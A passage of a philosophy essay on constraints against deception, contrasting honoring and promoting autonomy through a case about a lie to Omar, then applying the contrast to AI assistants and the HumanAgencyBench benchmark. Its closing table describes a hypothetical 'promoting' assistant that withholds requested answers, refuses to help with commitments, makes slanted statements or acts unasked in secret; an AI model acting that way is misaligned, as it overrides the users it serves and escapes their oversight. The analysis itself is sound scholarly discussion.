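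Vallentyne takes the objection more seriously when all the violations have the same victim. In his example, if Smith doesn't steal $100 from Jones today, he will steal $100 from Jones several times later. The separateness of persons can't explain why Smith shouldn't steal today, because Jones is the victim either way. Vallentyne thinks it may well be irrational to prohibit the first theft, but he leaves the question open.

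An honorer could allow this exception without giving up her answer about Omar. Like the patient Ann, Omar might prefer one lie to being the victim of all five. But when the five lies threaten his neighbors, Nadia can't assume he would agree to lose his house, since he wants to keep it.

### Whether the right act depends on the good

McNaughton and Rawling think we can accept that five deceptions are worse than one. They reject the assumption that the right act depends only on how good its results are. Following W. D. Ross, they point out that other people are related to us in many ways besides being possible beneficiaries of our acts. They may be our children, friends or creditors, or people to whom we have made promises. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house should do it even if breaking the promise would lead two other people to keep theirs.

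Promises show that an obligation can conflict with producing the most good, but they don't show that anyone has an obligation to a stranger like Omar. McNaughton and Rawling admit that constraints, unlike promises, protect people with whom we have no special relationship. They suggest that being someone's deceiver is itself a relationship we should avoid, or that our common humanity already gives us a moral relationship to everyone, which some acts breach. Their own example is torture, not deception. They don't claim to derive the constraint from anything more basic, but they reply that consequentialists also give no deeper reason why morality should be concerned only with increasing value.

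A critic can answer that the consequentialist's stopping point is more natural. *Non-Consequentialism Demystified* (Nye, Plunkett and Ku 2015) describes a seemingly "inexorable connection" between thinking that a state of affairs is good and thinking that we have reason to bring it about. It is much less obvious why we should have reason to avoid an act whose results are better. But Ross accepted a duty to produce as much good as possible, which he thought other duties could outweigh. So an honorer can agree that Nadia has a reason to lie, since lying would result in four fewer deceptions, but deny that it is her only reason.

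This makes Nadia's refusal coherent, but it may still seem self-centered. *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns, 2021) separates these two worries. The first is that it is irrational to oppose a kind of harm yet refuse to minimize it. The second is that it seems morally inappropriate to care about anything except minimizing a harm when so many people face it. A person who says she must look after her own conduct first may avoid the charge of irrationality, but the five owners could reasonably ask why her conduct matters more than their homes.

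Frances Kamm, a leading defender of constraints, argues that they aren't mainly about the agent's conduct. Suppose Nadia herself mailed the five lies yesterday, now regrets it, and can stop them from taking effect only by tricking Omar today. If she wanted to have deceived as few people as possible, she should trick him, because her own total would fall from five to one. But it still seems wrong to trick Omar to undo lies she sent to other people, so the explanation must have something to do with him.

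*Constraints, you, and your victims* (Steuwer 2023) defends an account of this sort, which focuses on the agent's relation to the people she would violate. This partly answers the charge that Nadia is self-centered. She refuses because Omar has a claim against her, not because she weighs her moral record above five people's homes. The five owners have the same claim against the agents who are about to lie to them. They also have some claim to Nadia's help, and she might owe it to them to call the police or lose her job if that would save them. But she can't use Omar's house to help them without his agreement.

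### Inviolability as a status

Kamm, Thomas Nagel and Warren Quinn offer a deeper explanation of constraints. They argue that people have a valuable status, which Kamm and Nagel call inviolability, and that no one would have this status if morality allowed violating one person to minimize violations overall. A person is inviolable if others may not treat her in certain ways, whether or not anyone actually does.

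If Nadia may deceive Omar to protect five owners, then somebody else may deceive any of those owners to protect a larger number of people. So the permission lowers the status of all six people, including the five whose homes it saves. If the lie is forbidden, the five lose their homes, but nobody was entitled to deceive them. Richardson quotes a 1992 article in which Kamm writes that "the permission, not any actual violation of persons" makes people less inviolable. This argument is meant to resist the vacuum cleaner, because Nadia's lie can change how many violations occur but can't give people more of this status.

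McNaughton and Rawling consider three readings of this defense, mainly in Nagel's version. On one reading, people benefit from believing that they are inviolable because the belief gives them a sense of their own worth. That reading implies that we should spread the belief as widely as possible, even if one of us has to violate somebody in secret to do it. Nagel doesn't defend constraints in this way.

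Or perhaps inviolability is valuable in itself, and we should adopt a morality that includes it. McNaughton and Rawling object that we can't make people inviolable by choosing to, just as a parliament can make it illegal to trick people out of their homes but can't decide whether doing so is wrong. Nagel admits that more people might suffer violations under a morality that forbids violating one person to prevent violations of others. We would then have to weigh the value of inviolability against the extra violations, and defenders of constraints don't want the constraints to depend on that comparison.

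Nagel claims that people already have rights, and that part of the reason is that we would all be worse off without them. He concedes that this is "a curious type of argument". It would be better if every disease were curable, for example, but that is no reason to believe that every disease is. Nagel thinks such reasoning may be acceptable in ethics because its conclusion is moral and not factual, but McNaughton and Rawling see no reason to make an exception. They also share his worry that the argument is circular, because "inviolability" may just be another name for having rights.

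Nagel's argument fails to prove that constraints exist, for the reasons McNaughton and Rawling give, but it does better as a description of what is at stake for Omar. It explains why he could object to a rule that let Nadia trick him even if she never did, much as a tenant could object to a landlord's right to enter at will even if the landlord stayed away. McNaughton and Rawling treat constraints as basic, so they can accept this description without thinking it proves that constraints exist.

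Shelly Kagan, a critic of constraints, raises a different problem. People's status may depend on what others must do to save them, as well as on what others may not do to them. If morality allows Nadia to deceive Omar, each owner becomes less inviolable but more "saveable". Suppose the six owners don't know which of them lives in Omar's house, and each is equally likely to. Each then has a 5/6 chance of losing a home to a lie if Nadia refuses to deceive Omar, and a 1/6 chance if she deceives him. It isn't obvious that forbidding her lie gives these people a higher status.

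Bruns, who defends a version of the inviolability account, gives our moral standing priority over the significance of what might happen to us. But saveability is also a kind of standing, so this priority doesn't by itself settle which kind matters more. For autonomy, we have a reason to choose inviolability. An owner's standing is authority over their own affairs, and if the five owners could demand that Nadia save their homes by deceiving Omar, they would have a say over his affairs. This makes sense of the constraint, but it assumes that Omar's authority over his house holds however many other owners would benefit from overriding it, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that.

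### Pettit's universalizability argument

Pettit's universalizability argument in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* also applies to Nadia. If it is right for her not to deceive an owner, it is right for each of the other agents too, and on Pettit's view this gives her a reason to prefer that each of them refrain. By lying to Omar, she could get five agents to refrain instead of one.

For Pettit, applying a judgment to everyone means making the same judgment about each agent separately, without aiming at a pattern of behavior for the whole group. If a child is drowning near a crowded beach, it is right for anyone to swim out and help, but not for everyone to do so at once, because the swimmers would get in one another's way. Pettit thinks that making the same judgment about each agent is enough to push Nadia toward lying, because she has the same kind of reason to care about each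 agent's honesty as about her own.

Pettit suspects that many people who think they reject consequentialism would accept this conclusion. Someone who believes that criminals should get the punishment they deserve might want a court to pass an occasional exemplary sentence so that fewer offenders go unpunished. Pettit calls such a person a "reflexive consequentialist" because they promote a pattern in how people treat one another. The utilitarian of rights is another example.

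An honorer who wants to avoid this conclusion can, as Pettit suggests, treat "right" somewhat like "prudent". Nadia then means that refraining is right by her own standard, and there are two ways to generalize her judgment to every person X:

- It is right by Nadia's standard that X refrain.
- It is right by X's standard that X refrain.

If Nadia accepts the first, she again has a reason to want every agent to refrain. If she accepts only the second, she recognizes that the other agents have the same kind of obligation, but the fact that refraining is right for them gives her no reason to prefer that they do it. On Pettit's account, everyone can agree that refraining is right by Nadia's standard, just as everyone can agree that an investment is prudent for her, so the truth about what is right doesn't vary from person to person.

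Pettit thinks the drawback of honoring autonomy is that people can't justify their acts to one another by appealing to something they all have reason to want. He compares people who honor autonomy with patriots from different countries. Each patriot understands why the others serve their countries, because he serves his own, but they don't share a goal. Egoists understand one another in the same way. If Nadia explains her refusal to the five owners, she can say only that they would have found it justified in her position.

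Other philosophers have tried to avoid the problem without changing the meaning of "right". James Dreier suggests that calling an act right gives you a reason to want to do it yourself but no reason to want others to do it. McNaughton and Rawling would have Nadia say that each person ought to ensure that he himself refrains, and they deny that this gives her a reason to want other people to refrain. Pettit replies that both proposals have the same drawback as his own.

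The drawback is real but seems smaller for autonomy than Pettit's comparison suggests. Nadia can tell the five owners that Omar hadn't agreed to sell, and that she had no right to decide for him. They don't need to imagine themselves in her job to understand this, because each relies on the same principle when complaining about the lies. Nadia and the owners share the principle even though they don't share the goal of getting as many people as possible to follow it. Pettit would probably say that their points of view are still only similar.

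*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* presents a more recent argument about what an onlooker may prefer. Its example involves murders, but the argument can be adapted to Nadia's choice. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nadia doesn't lie, and the other five agents do | 5 |
| Success | Nadia lies to Omar, which stops the other five | 1 |
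| Failure | Nadia lies to Omar to stop the other five, but they lie anyway | 6 |
| Greed | Nadia lies to Omar for her own profit, and the other five lie too | 6 |

In this argument, to "strongly prefer" an outcome means to prefer it by more than the importance of avoiding one ordinary deception.

1. If a constraint makes it wrong for Nadia to choose success over refusal, an onlooker may prefer refusal to success.
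2. The onlooker should strongly prefer success to failure, because failure involves five more deceptions.
3. Failure is at least as good as greed, since Nadia at least means well.
4. So the onlooker may strongly prefer refusal to greed.
5. But greed adds only one ordinary deception to refusal, so nobody may strongly prefer refusal to greed.

The last two steps contradict each other. Nadia could avoid the contradiction by saying that the extra deception would be her own, so from her point of view it isn't an ordinary one. An onlooker can't say this about Nadia's lie, but he could deny the first step and hope that she lies, even though he thinks she shouldn't. A father may likewise hope that a clerk will move his daughter up a hospital waiting list and still think that the clerk ought to refuse. But the father is partial to his daughter, and it is more awkward for an impartial person who believes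 in constraints to hope that people break them.

### A test for responses to value

In *Three Methods of Ethics* (1997), a debate with Marcia Baron and Michael Slote, Pettit also proposed a test that any proper response to value must pass. If V is a value and R is a way of responding to it, then R-ing V must not differ from R-ing the R-ing of V. Pettit used this "non-iteration constraint" against the idea that we should respond to value by appreciating it. Appreciating music isn't the same as appreciating the appreciation of music, since you could appreciate an audience's delight in a symphony that bores you.

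McAleer (2008), in *Pettit's Non-iteration Constraint*, agrees that appreciation fails the test but argues that promotion fails it too. For example, a campaigner who wants as many people as possible to promote autonomy could spend her time recruiting promoters even when she would protect more people's autonomy by helping them directly. She would then be promoting the promotion of autonomy without promoting autonomy. McAleer concludes that Pettit must either give up promotion as a proper response to value or drop the test and lose his argument against appreciation.

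Honoring seems to pass the test more easily. If Nadia honors the honoring of autonomy, she honors autonomy in her own conduct, which she already does by not tricking Omar. So even if the test is a good one, it gives no reason to prefer promoting to honoring.

### The premises still in dispute

Most honorers can accept that deception is bad whoever commits it and that five deceptions are worse than one, though Nozick would deny that we may set the five owners' losses against Omar's. The main dispute is about the third premise, that someone who opposes deception must choose the outcome with less of it. If the purpose of Nadia's refusal to lie were to reduce deception, this would be true of her, because her refusal would defeat that purpose. But she refuses because the decision about his house belongs to Omar, and the number of other lies doesn't change that. The charge of irrationality therefore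 fails unless a promoter can show that every moral reason is a reason to improve outcomes. McNaughton and Rawling deny this, and neither Scheffler's point about values nor Pettit's argument proves it.

It is harder to reject Pettit's premise that judging an act right gives us a reason to prefer that others do it. An honorer can accept this premise and deny that it entitles her to use Omar, but then what she prefers may differ from what she has a duty to do. She still has to explain what an impartial onlooker should hope Nadia will do.

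## Whether each view can be restated as the other

Nadia refuses to lie to Omar even though her lie would prevent five other lies. A promoter who counts deceptions thinks she chooses badly, but perhaps he gives her own lie too little weight. If we give it enough weight, Nadia may be maximizing something. Philosophers call this rewriting "consequentializing" a theory. A promoter can also move toward honoring, by binding herself not to deceive people because doing so has the best results. If either restatement worked completely, the honorer and the promoter would do the same things and differ only in how they describe them.

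### Turning the constraint into a score

Suppose each deception counts −1, whoever commits it. Nadia scores −1 if she lies and −5 if she refuses, so she should lie.

Now let her own deceptions count −L and everyone else's −1. Lying scores −L and refusing scores −5, so she should refuse if L is greater than 5. L acts as a threshold, so if L is 10, she should not lie to prevent nine deceptions but should lie to prevent eleven. The same function covers uncertain cases. If her lie has probability p of stopping n deceptions, lying scores −L − n(1 − p) and refusing scores −n, so she should lie only if p × n is greater than L. If L is 10 and twenty owners are in danger, she should lie only if the chance of success is greater than one half.

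An absolute constraint would require an infinite L, and a careful remark that might mislead would then count as badly as a plain lie.

The weight L also fails if Nadia is the person who would commit the later violations. Suppose that by lying to Omar today she would avoid telling five similar lies next month. Lying scores −L and refusing scores −5L, so she should lie however large L is. According to Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, Jennie Louise and other philosophers answer this problem by making the ranking relative to the time as well as to the agent. A deception that Nadia commits now counts −L, and every other deception counts −1, including her own later ones. With L at 10, the three functions give these results:

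| Weights | One lie now prevents five lies by others | One lie now prevents five of her own later lies |
|---|---|---|
| Every lie counts −1 | −1 against −5: lie | −1 against −5: lie |
| Her own lies count −10, others' −1 | −10 against −5: refuse | −10 against −50: lie |
| Her own lie now counts −10, all others −1 | −10 against −5: refuse | −10 against −5: refuse |

The last function also handles Kamm's case, in which Nadia mailed five lies yesterday and could stop them only by tricking Omar today. Yesterday's lies now count −1 each, and tricking Omar would count as worse than all five together, so she should not trick him.

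But under this function, what Nadia should do on one day can conflict with what she should do on the next. Suppose that on Monday she can sign an agreement that will force her to lie to Omar on Tuesday but will stop two other agents from lying. On Monday, her Tuesday lie counts −1 and the two lies she would prevent count −2 in total, so she should sign. On Tuesday, her lie counts −10, so she should get out of the agreement if she can. An honorer would say that signing is already part of deceiving Omar. We can get this result by counting the signature as a violation that Nadia commits on Monday, but then we need to know which acts wrong Omar before we can calculate anything.

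### Why the weight has to refer to Nadia

A function can rule out Nadia's lie without mentioning her. Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, suggests treating a bad act done to stop other bad acts as a worse kind of act, whoever does it. Suppose a lie told to stop other lies counts −6 and an ordinary lie counts −1. Nadia then scores −6 if she lies to Omar and −5 if she refuses and five ordinary lies are told, so she should refuse.

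This gives a strange result for other people. Suppose Priya, who works in the same office, can intercept Nadia's letter to Omar. If she does, the other agents will tell five ordinary lies, for a total of −5. If she doesn't, Nadia's lie will stop them, for a total of −6. So Priya would have to intercept the letter. In Cullity's torture example, he thinks people who accept constraints usually believe that you shouldn't torture one person to save two from torture, but also that a bystander shouldn't stop you if you do. No single ranking can support both judgments, because you and the bystander are choosing between the same two outcomes.

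A ranking relative to the agent can support both choices. Nadia compares −10 with −5 and refuses. None of the lies would be Priya's, so she compares −1 with −5 and leaves the letter alone.

I expect some honorers to reject this verdict about Priya, since it is Omar's house and a warning would deceive nobody. But they can think that Priya *may* warn him without thinking that she *must* intercept the letter to the detriment of five other owners. The neutral function implies that she must, so it still fits their beliefs poorly.

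### How far the restatement reaches

James Dreier consequentializes a theory by taking the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and building them into the act's consequences. Douglas Portmore uses a similar method and claims that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts about which acts are right. Campbell Brown has argued against strong versions of this claim.

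Moral dilemmas are one exception. Suppose a woman has promised the same evening to two friends, and an honorer thinks she will act wrongly whichever promise she keeps. We can't assign scores that give this result, because if she has only two options, at least one has the highest score, and the rule permits it. Someone who thinks that every choice includes at least one permissible option can ignore this exception.

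Cullity reports that Dreier and Louise argue that consequentialism is inescapable because such restatements succeed. If Nadia has been maximizing a function, perhaps she has been a consequentialist without realizing it.

Hurley replies that we can rewrite consequentialist theories just as easily, by treating whatever makes outcomes better or worse as a reason for or against acting. His example is egoism, the view that each person should bring about what is best for herself. An egoist can say that everyone should perform the best action, the one supported by decisive reasons, and that the only such reasons concern the agent's own good. A promoter of autonomy can say the same, with people's autonomy in place of the agent's good, and she would still lie to Omar. If this rewriting doesn't make her an honorer, it is hard to see why giving Nadia a function should make her a promoter.

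Hurley also argues against a promoter who counts violations neutrally. Suppose we count an act as a violation because it breaks a claim that limits what others may do, even for the overall good. Anyone who counts violations in this sense has already accepted that such limits exist, so she can't say that agents may do whatever makes the total smallest. A promoter could avoid this by counting deceptions as bad events, like illnesses. But then she is no longer counting broken claims, and an honorer thinks deceiving Omar is wrong because it breaks a claim.

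### Whether the score explains anything

The consequentialist version might still be better if it explained more. Many philosophers find it compelling that doing what is best is always permissible. Nadia's refusal seems to conflict with this idea, and her function seems to remove the conflict by making refusal the best option from her point of view.

Hurley agrees that the idea is compelling, but he objects that consequentialists take "best" to mean the best outcome, when it could also mean the best action. Nadia can agree that she should perform the best action and say that this is refusing to deceive Omar. She doesn't have to claim that a world with five deceptions is better than a world with one. The world with five may not even be better for her, since she may lose her job.

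The phrase "better relative to Nadia" is also unclear if it doesn't mean better for her or better overall. Mark Schroeder, whom Hurley quotes, says he doesn't understand it. Cullity calls something good relative to a person if it is fitting for that person to favor it. For example, if my daughter and your son both get good jobs, both events are good, but it makes sense for me to celebrate my daughter's success more than your son's. On this definition, refusing is better relative to Nadia if it is fitting for her to prefer the outcome in which she hasn't deceived Omar. This is intelligible, and it doesn't depend on accepting consequentialism.

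Cullity's definition answers Schroeder, but it also gives Cullity his main objection to the theory. Presumably, it is fitting for Nadia to prefer that outcome because she has strong reasons not to deceive Omar. So the reasons against the lie explain why the outcome is worse relative to her, while a consequentialist needs the badness of the outcome to explain why the lie is wrong. Hurley makes a related point about theories that rank actions first and then rank outcomes to match, calling the ranking of outcomes an "explanatory fifth wheel".

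This objection is persuasive because of how we arrive at L. We ask how many deceptions would justify Nadia in lying to Omar, and call the answer L. We don't first measure how bad the world would be relative to Nadia if she lied, and find that it is, say, ten times as bad as if someone else had lied. Cullity defends the consequentialist against the charge that she can only derive her ranking from her opinions about right and wrong. She could begin with considered judgments about both value and rightness, and adjust each in light of the other. But she would then need some judgment about L that didn't already depend on what Nadia may do to Omar, and it is difficult to think of one.

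Cullity has two further objections. The first is that the theory makes the wrongness of torture depend on whether the world contains *my* torturing someone. This seems self-regarding, and it is more plausible that the wrongness depends on the respect owed to the victim, who in our example is Omar. The second concerns competition. If two researchers are racing to cure cancer, it is fitting for each to prefer to get there first, but neither acts wrongly by letting the other win. A consequentialist would therefore have to separate the preferences that bear on right and wrong from those that don't. The obvious way to do so is to ask which acts are wrong, but that is what the theory is supposed to explain.

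Hurley thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether every reason for action is a reason to bring about some state of affairs. If so, consequentialists have a strong case. But if some reasons simply favor doing something, such as telling Omar the truth, then Nadia's function describes her choices without explaining them.

### Promoters who bind themselves

The second attempt keeps the promoter's scores, so every deception still counts −1, and keeps promotion as the criterion of right action, but it changes the promoter's decision procedure. In their 1986 paper "Restrictive Consequentialism", Pettit and the economist Geoffrey Brennan argued that consequentialists have reason to restrict their own calculations when calculating would destroy some of the benefits they want. Pettit applied the idea to rights in *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988).

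If Ruth's doctor recalculates before every appointment whether to be honest with her, she knows that he will be honest only as long as honesty keeps the total number of deceptions low. She would be more secure if he treated the question as settled. A doctor who wants to give his patients that security therefore has to give up some opportunities to reduce the total.

We can use invented numbers to work out how many chances to prevent lies he should give up. Suppose that over his career he gets six chances to prevent two lies by telling one, two chances to prevent five, and one chance to prevent fifty. Taking every chance prevents a net 6 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 49 = 63 lies. Suppose also that his patients' security, measured in the same units, is worth 25 if he never lies, 20 if he lies only to prevent at least ten lies, and nothing if he lies whenever doing so lowers the total number of lies.

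| The doctor's policy | Lies avoided on balance | Patients' security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie whenever this lowers the number of lies | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Lie only to prevent ten or more | 49 | 20 | 69 |
| Never lie | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The promoter should choose the middle policy. This policy is a constraint with a threshold, which an honorer who sets L near 10 would also accept, and the promoter has reached it without giving her own lies any special weight.

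But her threshold depends on the size of the practice. With a quarter as many patients, the security the middle policy provides might be worth only 5. The total would then be 54, and the doctor should go back to lying whenever it lowers the count. An honorer wouldn't accept this, because Ruth's claim to the truth isn't weaker when her doctor has fewer patients.

Under a fourth policy, the doctor lets everyone believe that he never lies, and secretly takes every chance to reduce the total. If nobody finds out, and security consists only in what patients believe, this policy scores 63 + 25 = 88, the highest of the four. A promoter who wants to rule it out needs a reason to think that the deceived patients are missing something.

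### Respect as a robust disposition

Pettit's more recent work supplies that reason. In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review of Pettit's 2015 book of the same name, Hurley explains that Pettit distinguishes "thin" benefits from "rich" goods. Being told the truth and being left alone to make your own choice are thin benefits, and the corresponding rich goods are honesty and respect. Someone gives you a rich good only if he provides the thin benefit robustly, meaning he would still provide it if circumstances changed in various ways, for example if it became inconvenient for him.

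If two doctors tell Ruth the truth, one because he is honest and the other because a lie would gain him nothing today, both do what is right, but only the first gives her honesty. In *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, Pettit compares conduct like the second doctor's to that of a fair-weather friend. He thinks someone who is friendly only when it is useful isn't really a friend, even if it is useful to a third party or to humanity as a whole, and that fair-weather respect is likewise fake.

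On this view, the secretive doctor's patients lack something valuable even if they never discover it. According to Pettit, this is because respect protects us from other people's wills. You are vulnerable to a man who can harm you whenever he sees a good enough reason, even if he is very unlikely to find one. The fourth policy would then provide no real security and score 63 at most. Pettit has since argued that consequentialism stops conflicting with human psychology to the extent that it counts goods like these.

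Hurley doubts that a robust disposition is enough. If a stranger were conditioned to do you favors reliably, you might be glad of the favors, but he wouldn't be your friend. *A Conversive Theory of Respect* contains a partial answer. In it, Pettit requires a respectful person to act intentionally and willingly, in response to the fact that the other person is an able-minded adult, so a compulsive habit isn't respect. This requirement seems to exclude the conditioned stranger. It also makes it harder for a promoter to give himself the disposition by some trick, since he has to come to see Ruth's being an able-minded adult as a reason.

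### The cowboy and the red flag

A promoter with a robust disposition still has to know when to depart from it. Pettit compares him to a cowboy who lets the herd move on its own and intervenes only if an animal strays. The promoter likewise usually tells the truth without thinking about the total, but he deliberates when a case raises a "red flag". In Pettit's example, someone asks where your friend is, and you realize that the person asking may intend to murder her.

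Hurley asks what should count as straying. If the doctor reconsiders whenever honesty fails to produce the best results, he will reconsider when lying to Ruth would prevent two other lies. But then his honesty depended on the total number of lies all along, and by Pettit's account he never had the disposition. If he doesn't reconsider in such cases, he has the disposition, but he will sometimes pass up a lie that would have reduced the number of lies.

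Pettit could accept the second result and say that the value of the disposition makes up for the loss. In the table it does, since the middle policy scores 69 and lying case by case scores 63. This defends having the disposition, but it defends each refusal only if the doctor couldn't make an exception without losing the disposition's value. That may be so, because a disposition that allows this exception is a different and less valuable one.

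Also, only a large good, such as Pettit's example of saving innocent lives, can override respect. Ruth's doctor can then be respectful and still lie to a murderer. If any improvement in the total could override respect, Pettit's contrast between respect and its fair-weather imitation would almost disappear.

Pettit argues that other theories have the same difficulty, because any principle of right action can conflict with the dispositions of a loving, honest or respectful person. Hurley denies this. He says that for a Kantian, the reasons of honesty and respect are the fundamental reasons of right action, so she has no further principle that could require her to suspend them. That is true of someone who treats the constraint against lying as absolute. But someone who honors the constraint and allows exceptions when the stakes are high enough has to notice when they are, so she too needs something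 like a red flag. She needs it for cases where a lie might save a life, and she can ignore small differences in the number of lies without failing by her own criterion.

Hurley's other objection is that Pettit's argument gives everyone a reason to want *other people* to be robustly respectful, since that protects us from their wills, but it is less clear why a promoter should keep the disposition himself if he could do more good without it. Suppose a headmaster could make two hundred pupils robustly respectful by telling a series of lies that only someone without the disposition would tell. If each pupil's respect is worth as much as his, then as a promoter he should give up the disposition and tell the lies.

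### The practical differences that remain

If an honorer and a maximizer agree on which acts are violations, give the same L to a violation they would commit now, and don't believe in moral dilemmas, they will always make the same choices. They may still argue differently about a new case. If someone proposes lowering L from 10 to 3, the honorer will ask how this could be justified to Omar. The maximizer has to ask how bad it is, relative to Nadia, that the world contains her lie, though Cullity's objection suggests that the maximizer will end up asking about Omar as well.

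The self-binding promoter rarely acts differently from the honorer in ordinary cases, but she sometimes does. Her threshold depends on how many people benefit from her reliability, as the small practice showed, and it also changes near the end of a relationship. Suppose a doctor could drop his disposition not to deceive just before seeing his last patient, and that deceiving her would prevent two lies elsewhere. His earlier patients have already benefited from the disposition, so only her security would be lost. If that security is worth less than one lie, the promoter's view implies that he should drop the disposition and deceive her, whereas an honorer would treat her as he treated his first patient.

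A promoter can reply that nobody switches a disposition on and off like this, and that a doctor who could would never have had the robust kind. This is probably true of most people. But then the last patient is safe because of a fact about human psychology, and a promoter who found an exception would not object to using it.

The two would also answer differently if Ruth asked, "Would you ever deceive me to prevent other deceptions?" Someone who honors autonomy can say that he wouldn't, unless something like saving lives were at stake. An equally candid self-binding promoter has to add that he follows this policy because it has the best results, and that he would want to drop it if it didn't. Ruth might reasonably feel less secure after hearing this, and his honesty would then reduce the benefit that led him to adopt the policy.

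## How the two readings change an assistant's replies to one user

People now bring questions like Ruth's to AI assistants as well as to doctors. Developers can build an assistant on either reading of respect for autonomy. An honoring assistant never violates anyone's autonomy, and within that limit it tries to do what the user asks. A promoting assistant gives whichever reply should lead people to run their own lives most fully, even if the user asked for something else.

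The table compares the two assistants' replies to seven requests. The last column takes lost trust into account. A user who notices an assistant steering her can ignore it or switch to another, and the first assistant can then do little for her autonomy. A careful assistant that aims to promote autonomy therefore considers that loss when choosing how to reply.

| Situation | Honoring reply | Promoting reply | If the promoter counts lost trust |
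|---|---|---|---|
| A student wants the answer and not a lesson | Gives the answer and offers to explain | Gives hints | Often agrees with the honorer |
| A user hands over all her weekly planning | Plans the week as she wants it | Leaves part of the planning to her, as practice | Often agrees |
| A user asks to hear no more alternatives | Stops, but reports facts that change what he agreed to | Keeps mentioning options | Often agrees |
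| A user wants help with a binding commitment | Explains the terms, then helps | Presses for a way out, or refuses | Agrees to help, but presses harder |
| A slanted statement would get a user out of a controlling relationship | Tells her the truth plainly | Makes the slanted statement | Still disagrees in many cases |
| A user wants a manipulative message to someone else | Declines and offers an honest version | Declines unless the message would free someone | Usually agrees |
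| The assistant could act unasked to free a third person | Refuses to help control her, but does nothing in secret | Acts if success is likely enough | Still disagrees in many cases |

### HumanAgencyBench

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how well assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by taking action. Agency in this sense is close to autonomy but doesn't include the right to decide. They had one language model write messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six assistant behaviors, and sent them to 25 models. Another model marked each reply out of ten, subtracting points for listed faults.

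Sorted by the two readings, the behaviors look like this:

| Behavior | What the imaginary user does | Reading it fits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Holds an unusual value and asks which option to choose | Honoring | 42.1% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance and asks not to hear the answer | Honoring | 33.5% |
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for advice but leaves out a crucial fact | Both | 24.2% |
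| Correct Misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement and no request | Mostly promoting | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Begs the assistant to make a major decision for her | Promoting | 39.2% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Suggests that the assistant be her friend, mentor or therapist | Mostly promoting | 33.0% |

Encourage Learning counts as honoring because its users *ask* for hints, so an assistant that gives hints is doing what they want. If they asked for the answer and the assistant still gave hints, it would be promoting. We therefore can't infer from a high score how an assistant would treat a student who wants no lesson. Maintain Social Boundaries also has an honoring element, since an assistant loses points for claiming human feelings it doesn't have.

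Anthropic's models had the highest average of any developer's on deferring decisions (59.5 percent) and the lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1 percent). xAI's models averaged 17.8 and 52.0 percent. So in 2025, at least on these two tests, Anthropic's models leaned towards promoting autonomy and xAI's towards honoring it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on both, scoring 80.5 percent on deferring decisions and 65.1 percent on avoiding value manipulation.

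Sturgeon and colleagues also tested nine models from 2026 under different standing instructions. One was to support the user's autonomy, and another was to follow requests directly. On average, models scored 30.1 points higher on deferring decisions under the autonomy instruction than under the other, but only 2.8 points higher on correcting misinformation. Some of the increase in deferring is simple obedience, since the autonomy instruction mentioned not taking control of important decisions. Even so, by adding a few sentences to the standing instructions, a company can largely determine whether its assistant will decide for a user.

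The benchmark uses single machine-written messages, and people disagree about what counts as support. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, the marking model's scores matched their average better than individual people's scores did. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from trying to maximize the score.

### The student who wants the answer

Lena, a university student, is working through ungraded practice problems in statistics. She asks for the answer to one and says she doesn't want a lesson. An assistant that honors autonomy gives her the answer and offers to explain the method, because she decides how much statistics to learn. An assistant that promotes autonomy gives her a hint, because working the problem out may prepare her to solve similar ones without help.

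The best-known evidence for giving hints is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial with nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost, it ran in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. One group practiced with textbooks and notes, a second used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as guiding students with hints. GPT Base improved practice grades by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, so although its hints greatly improved grades during practice, their main effect afterward was to prevent a loss.

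Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the second experiment, participants worked on eleven fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then did three more without AI. The AI group solved 71 percent of the last three, compared with 77 percent for the others. In the AI group, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65 percent. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomized, although the groups had done about equally well on a pretest. The experiment took about fifteen minutes, and the last three problems came right after the first eleven, so we don't know whether the effect lasts.

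Other trials give promoters less support. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a randomly chosen group use any AI tool. On a test without AI, students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The gains faded for students who had the AI write for them, but only a handful did so (9 percent of the AI users). *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students in a proof-writing course who had earlier access to AI help got better homework scores, but about the same scores on the next midterm (69.95 on average, against 71.52 for those who got access later).

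People seem to learn less when the AI does the work for them, which is what Lena wants. But one practice problem makes little difference, and if she dislikes hints, she can open another chatbot. Suppose a hint is worth 1 unit of future autonomy if she accepts it. With probability q she leaves instead, and the assistant loses the chance to help her on other evenings, which is worth 5 units. The expected gain from hinting is:

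(1 − q) × 1 − q × 5 = 1 − 6q

The promoter should give the hint only if q is below 1/6, or about 17 percent. A student who has just said she doesn't want a lesson may well be more likely than that to leave. In that case the promoter, like the honorer, gives her the answer and offers an explanation.

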